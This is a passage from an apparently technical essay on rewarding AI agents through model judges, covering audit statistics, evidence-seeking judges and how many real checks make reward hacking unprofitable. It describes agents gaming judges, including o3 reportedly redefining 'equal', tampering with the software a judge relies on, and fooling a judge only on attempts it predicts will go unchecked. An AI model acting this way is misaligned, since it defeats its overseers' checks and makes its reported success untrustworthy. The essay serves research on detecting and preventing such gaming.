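| Judge compares prediction with real observation, yes or no | 14.5 | 31.3 |
| Judge compares prediction with real observation, graded score | 3.6 | 33.7 |
| Task success only | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| Prediction first, then task success | 87.9 | 43.7 |

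The format-only row shows that better formatting alone does not explain the agent's improvement. The predictions also improved. Two people who didn't know which model had made each prediction checked whether it contained the information the agent would need. The share that did rose from 11% to 67% in ALFWorld and from 13% to 61% in τ²-Bench.

The judge's results are more surprising, because it was a much larger model and was given the real observation. In one example, the agent predicted that it would see the contents of a countertop, or whether there was anything special about it. The real observation listed an apple, bread, knives, a potato and several other objects. The judge gave the prediction full marks although it named none of them. Real evidence therefore doesn't prevent reward hacking if the judge that compares answers with it accepts vague ones.

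A prediction reward also has a narrower purpose than a reward for success. An agent that correctly predicts that a drawer will stay shut has learned something about drawers without opening one. In ALFWorld, training on prediction alone left the agent far below the 81.0% it reached by training on task success. Prediction helped as preparation, adding about seven points when training on task success followed. It also made fuller use of each real attempt, because an attempt of 30 steps gives one pass-or-fail result but up to 30 observations.

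### Judges that look for evidence

Sometimes a judge makes a mistake because the recording doesn't contain a fact it needs. Hu and colleagues distinguish the underlying state of a computer (its files, databases, hidden settings and so on) from what the agent observes, which is typically a screenshot. Suppose an agent trying to cancel a subscription clicks "Cancel" and sees a thank-you page, but the cancellation takes effect only when someone follows a link in an email. A judge that sees only the screenshots would probably accept the attempt, but one that could open the account page would find the subscription still active.

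A judge that seeks evidence would decide which fact distinguishes success from failure, check it in the live environment, and only then give its verdict. The verdict could then include information that was in neither the judge nor the recording, so the limit on what a frozen judge can teach would no longer apply. A robot's judge could do this by tugging at the cup or looking from another camera.

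Suppose 10% of attempts succeed, and a judge that sees only recordings accepts 95% of successes and 20% of failures. About 65% of the attempts it accepts will be failures. If looking up one fact exposes 90% of those failures, the share falls to 16%, so a judge that can look up that fact still needs checking.

Each lookup takes time, and Hu and colleagues name slow interfaces as a reason developers are turning to world models. A lookup can also change what it examines, as when opening an email marks it as read, so the judge should work on a copy where possible. Tampering is harder to deal with. An agent that can redefine "equal", as o3 did, could also mislead a judge that relies on software the agent has modified, so the judge needs tools the agent can't change.

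### What an audit can establish

An audit compares a sample of verdicts with what really happened. Suppose a developer picks 300 accepted attempts at random, checks each one, and finds that they all succeeded. If a share p of all accepted attempts were failures, the chance of finding none in n checks would be $(1-p)^n$. The highest p that leaves a 5% chance of such a clean result is

$$p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}$$

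| Accepted attempts checked, with no failures found | Highest plausible share of failures (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If 300 checks of accepted attempts find no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accepted attempts are failures. A single failure among the 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6%. Small tests leave much more doubt. In *VLAW*, the improved world model showed one of 20 real failures as a success, which is consistent with a true error rate as high as 22%. Checking accepted attempts also can't reveal successes that the judge rejected, so the developer has to check some rejected attempts too.

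The result applies only to the policy that produced the attempts. If one accepted attempt in 1,000 uses a trick that the judge wrongly accepts, 300 checks will miss it 74% of the time, and further training can make it common. In the simple model of training used earlier, suppose the trick always earns 1 and real successes earn 0.95 on average. Raising the trick's share of accepted attempts from 1% to 10% then takes about five times as much training as raising true success from 1% to 99% when the only alternative is ordinary failure. If the judge accepts only half of real successes, the same increase in the trick's share takes about a quarter as much training as that rise in true success.

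Strict thresholds like the one in *VLAW* remove some false positives but also reject more real successes, which gives any trick that still fools the judge a bigger advantage over them. A developer with a strict judge should therefore audit more often.

Audits can also correct the judge's overall score. Let $J$ be a verdict and $Y$ the true outcome, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the judge rates N attempts and the developer checks a random n of them, an estimate of true success is

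$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(Y_j-J_j)$$

Suppose the judge accepts 62% of 10,000 attempts, and in 200 checks against real outcomes, it accepted seven failures and rejected three successes. The correction is (3 − 7)/200, or minus two points, so the estimate is 60%. Its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is about 1.6 points, compared with 3.5 for the 200 real outcomes alone. Combined with the judge's verdicts, the 200 checks are as informative as almost 900 checks alone. If the judge had been wrong about 30% of the time in both directions, its verdicts would have added nothing.

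### How many checks would stop a trick?

Real outcomes can also go directly into the reward. In the earlier example of the empty gripper, the judge accepts the trick every time but only 95% of real successes. Suppose the developer checks a random share s of attempts and uses the true outcome as the reward for those. The trick now earns $1-s$ on average, and a real success earns $0.95(1-s)+s$. Real success earns more once s is above about 4.8%. If the judge accepts the trick at a rate b and real successes at a lower rate a, the general condition is

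$$s>\frac{b-a}{1+b-a}$$

If the judge accepts only half of real successes, the developer would have to check a third of all attempts. The checks would have to continue throughout training, because the trick becomes more rewarding again when they stop.

Penalizing failures can reduce the number of real checks needed. If an attempt that the judge would have accepted earns −10 instead of 0 when a check shows that it failed, the share of attempts that must be checked falls from 4.8% to about 0.45%, or one in 220. Train companies use the same principle when they charge high fines and inspect few tickets. But under GRPO, one −10 would shrink the differences among the other attempts in its group. The calculation also assumes that the real check is reliable and that the agent can't tell which attempts the developer will check. An agent that could tell might fool the judge only on the unchecked attempts.

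Retraining the judge gets more use out of each real-world check, because the judge can apply what it learns to every later attempt. In *VLAW*, success labels for about 250 real attempts trained a judge that then rated 5,000 imagined ones. This works only if the recording shows whether an attempt succeeded; otherwise the developer needs another camera or a scale.

### An experiment to find the minimum

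Chen and colleagues conclude that open-ended self-improvement "remains bounded by grounding requirements". They also report that almost all the new self-revising systems they surveyed check their criticism against something external, such as the result of running code. This supports the view that judged agents need outside evidence, but it doesn't show how much they need. The robot experiments offer a few points of reference. The WoVR comparison comes closest to measuring the amount, but it tested only two amounts of data from the same policy and never reduced the number of real attempts towards zero.

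An experiment to find the minimum would need tasks that a program can check exactly, such as those in LIBERO. The researchers could then check every attempt for their own records but use only a limited share of the results in training. They would keep the starting policy, the tasks and the amount of training the same, and vary three things:

- **The share of attempts with a real outcome:** 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100%.
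- **The timing of those outcomes:** all at the start of training or spread evenly through it.
- **The quality of the judge:** one weak and one strong.

Timing makes no difference at 0% or 100%, so each judge would need eight conditions. Three runs of each would bring the experiment to 48 runs. Every run should continue well after the judge's scores level off, because the policy trained with a weak judge on medical questions improved for 200 steps before it declined. The researchers would need about 1,500 test attempts per condition, on tasks the agent had not practised, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 65% true success.

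Planting a known flaw in each judge would also let the researchers measure how often it accepts a trick that exploits the flaw and how often it accepts real successes. The formula above would then predict the rate of checking at which the trick is no longer worthwhile. If the policy gave up the trick near that rate, developers could use the formula to plan their checks. If checking 1% of attempts throughout training worked better than checking 10% at the start, the WoVR result about fresh attempts would apply to rewards as well as to world models. Repeating the experiment while also retraining the judge on the outcomes of the checks would show how many checks retraining saves.

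The researchers should then repeat at least two of the conditions on a physical robot. In LIBERO, a program can check the exact position of a simulated cup, but checks on a real robot can be wrong, and the robot's joints wear over time.
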